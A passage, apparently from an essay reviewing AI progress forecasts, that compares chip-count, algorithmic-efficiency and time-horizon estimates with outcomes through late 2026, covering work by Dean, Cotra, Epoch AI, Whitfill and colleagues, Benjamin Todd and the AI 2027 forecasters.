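| 2027 | 100 | about 125, if growth is 2.5-fold |

The 2025 estimate counts chips sold, so it is comparable to Dean's count of chips produced. Epoch AI also estimates that the total tripled during 2025, which implies a total of about 7 million at the start of that year. Dean's starting number was therefore too high and his assumed growth rate too low, and the two errors nearly cancelled.

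The forecast looks sound so far. The world would pass 100 million around October 2027 if growth is 2.5-fold a year, or in the spring of 2028 if it is twofold. Recent shipments point to the earlier date. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with a tenth as much computing power as all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025.

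Dean's split of growth between extra silicon and better silicon was less accurate. A Blackwell chip does about 2.5 times the work of an H100 but contains twice as much silicon, so it gains only about 25% per unit of area. Extra silicon therefore probably contributed more to growth in 2025, and better silicon less, than Dean expected. Computing power has also become concentrated sooner than Dean expected. Dean forecast that the leading company's share would rise from 5% at the end of 2024 to between 15% and 20% by the end of 2027, but OpenAI already had 10% to 15% of the working total at the end of 2025.

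### Algorithmic progress

Cotra misjudged algorithmic progress, which chip counts leave out. Researchers measure it by how much less computing it takes each year to train a model to a fixed level of ability. If that training took 10²⁵ operations last year and takes 2 × 10²⁴ this year, algorithms have become five times as efficient, and the same chips can train five times as many such models in the same time.

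Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the margins of error of published figures run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. It gives a best guess of tenfold a year, including the later stages of training, with an 80% range of twofold to 50-fold. The rate is hard to measure because companies rarely disclose how much computing they used, benchmarks become too easy within a few years, and the best laboratories have better methods than the rest at any given time, which confounds the statistics. One well-known study found a 22,000-fold gain in language models between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an argument that correcting for such biases could cut the total gain about tenfold, which would leave twofold a year.

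A rate of tenfold a year is hard to explain by changes in model design. At that rate, the nearly six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 would have brought a gain of almost a millionfold, yet their designs are broadly similar. Better training data probably explains much of the gain. Developers now filter text heavily, generate some of it with other models, and buy more from specialist firms. They can also train a small model to copy a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's ability with 3% of the computing.

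*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* offers another explanation, that some inventions help more as models get bigger. The experiments compared a modern transformer with the older type of network it replaced. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10¹⁵ operations of training, and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trends to 10²³ operations gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold, nearly all of it from the transformer itself and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. This is a large extrapolation, since none of the experiments went beyond 10¹⁸ operations. But if it is even roughly right, a good part of the progress that seems to come from new ideas comes from one or two old ones that help more as developers buy more chips, and algorithmic progress would slow when growth in computing slows.

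### If computing growth slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how such a slowdown would affect AI progress. They measured progress by the time horizon, a metric devised by METR, a group that tests AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete half the time, measured by the hours a human expert would need. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months.

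Their model has two equations. The time horizon Y depends on effective compute, the product of algorithmic efficiency A and training compute C:

Y = F(A × C).

Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need computing, E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where λ is how strongly experiments speed up progress, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If E grows at a steady rate, A settles into growing at λ/β times that rate. Training and experiments have both grown exponentially, and so has the time horizon. Putting these facts together gives

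growth rate of Y = c × growth rate of computing,

with c a constant. The rates here are logarithmic, so half of fivefold growth is √5, or 2.2-fold. If computing slowed that much, the time horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven. Going from a day's work to a month's takes 4.4 doublings, so it would take 61 months instead of 31.

Whitfill and colleagues checked one part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which has models of several sizes trained in nearly the same way. Within a family, the time horizon should rise as a power of training compute, with the same exponent in both families. After accounting for differences between model families and benchmarks, a single exponent explained 91% of the remaining variation, or 95% after a correction for models trained on an inefficient mix of size and data. The gains flattened slightly at the top of the range,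 and Whitfill and colleagues don't regard two families as decisive evidence.

Under OpenAI's own spending projections, computing growth slows from about 2028, and a one-month time horizon arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. If the system has to succeed 80% of the time, the one-month horizon arrives seven years later than under the simple trend. Harder milestones have longer delays because more of the progress toward them has to happen during the slowdown.

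The sizes of these delays are more useful than the dates, because AI has already advanced faster than the baseline. The model's larger weakness is its assumption that only computing limits algorithmic research. This excludes the possibility that AI systems do the research themselves and improve quickly on existing chips, and Whitfill and colleagues say the model stops applying if that begins.

### Is computing really what limits progress?

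Epoch AI describes AI progress as "dominated by scale", and both Whitfill's test and the transformer experiments fit that view. But on Epoch AI's own index of AI capabilities, the best score rose 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with six points a year for models without reasoning training. Growth in the computing used for training did not more than double over the same period, so a fixed ratio between computing and ability can't explain the faster improvement. Part of the explanation may be that reasoning models use extra computing when they answer.

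If better data explains the speed-up, a shortage of data could limit further progress. *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that AI abilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and suggests that better data is the more likely cause. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, reports that one of them expects later dates than their model gives because the model has no separate term for data. Data may be hard to produce artificially for some kinds of work.

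Others doubt that research can go as fast as the chips allow. Cotra points out that AI research takes judgment and creativity as well as programming, and that AI systems still seemed worse than human researchers at judgment and creativity in early 2026. Testing also takes time, and a better algorithm is of no use until someone trains a new AI system with it. When the *AI 2027* forecasters added this delay to their model, very fast progress became less likely. One of them also allows for unknown steps that have to happen one after another, by assuming a 25% chance that the move from automated programming to AI that matches top experts at almost everything takes at least six months, regardless of the model's result.

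These objections apply more to what happens after AI automates research than to the next few years. More chips also allow more experiments and more artificial data, so a shortage of computing would make each of the other limits worse.

### Most forecasters expected too little

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, scored forecasts, many of them his own, against 18 months of results. He found that the general public and superforecasters (people with the best records on geopolitical questions) had underestimated progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and only company leaders had overestimated it, though slightly.

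| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
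| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a maths problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were already higher than most. One cause of the error was that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress of the previous months would last, so Todd often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one.

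Not every forecast was too low. Todd's guess of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue may prove too high, and most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a survey about 2025 alone. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%, although forecasters underestimated the score on a test of hacking skills by 20 percentage points. Forecasters seem to predict a year ahead reasonably well. The larger errors were in longer-range forecasts, mostly about maths and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

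Cotra's latest forecasts fit the pattern. In January 2026 she expected the time horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February. That estimate is rough, with a 95% range of 5 to 66 hours, but the model solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Cotra now guesses the time horizon will pass 100 hours by December.

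*AI 2027* has been among the more accurate forecasts, though many readers took it for an extreme scenario. Its writers estimate that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace it predicted. It underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

### The hardware forecasts in late 2026

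Transformative AI, as Cotra defines it, has not arrived, because the world economy is not growing ten times as fast as before. Her original date in the 2050s could therefore still be right. But AI systems have now solved hundreds of open mathematical problems and can finish programming tasks that take an expert more than a day, so it looks very unlikely that transformative AI will take another 25 years.

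The twelve-orders calculation is not much help in choosing an earlier date. Training compute has grown fivefold a year. If algorithmic progress is twofold a year, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, effective compute grows tenfold a year and the date is 2032. At the best guess of tenfold, the date is 2027. At the top of the range, 50-fold, it was 2025. The forecast level of machine intelligence was not reached then, so either algorithms have improved more slowly than that or the requirement is higher than Cotra's model implied, and nobody can tell which from the data. Better figures for chip production would hardly narrow this range of dates, because the uncertainty about algorithms is much larger.

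The *AI 2027* forecasters have since changed what they extrapolate. They never used the brain for their estimates of the requirement, and they now give most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Their simplest version starts with a median guess that programmers worked twice as fast in mid-2026, a gain of 1 over working without AI. This gain doubles every five months, and full automation of programming corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up, or a gain of 19. That takes

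log₂(19 / 1) × 5 = 21 months,

which leads to the spring of 2028. It is close to the mid-2028 median that one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had reached earlier in the year by other means, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The starting point is uncertain here too. If programmers were only 4% faster in mid-2026, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest possible figure, the same sum gives 44 months, and the date moves to early 2030.
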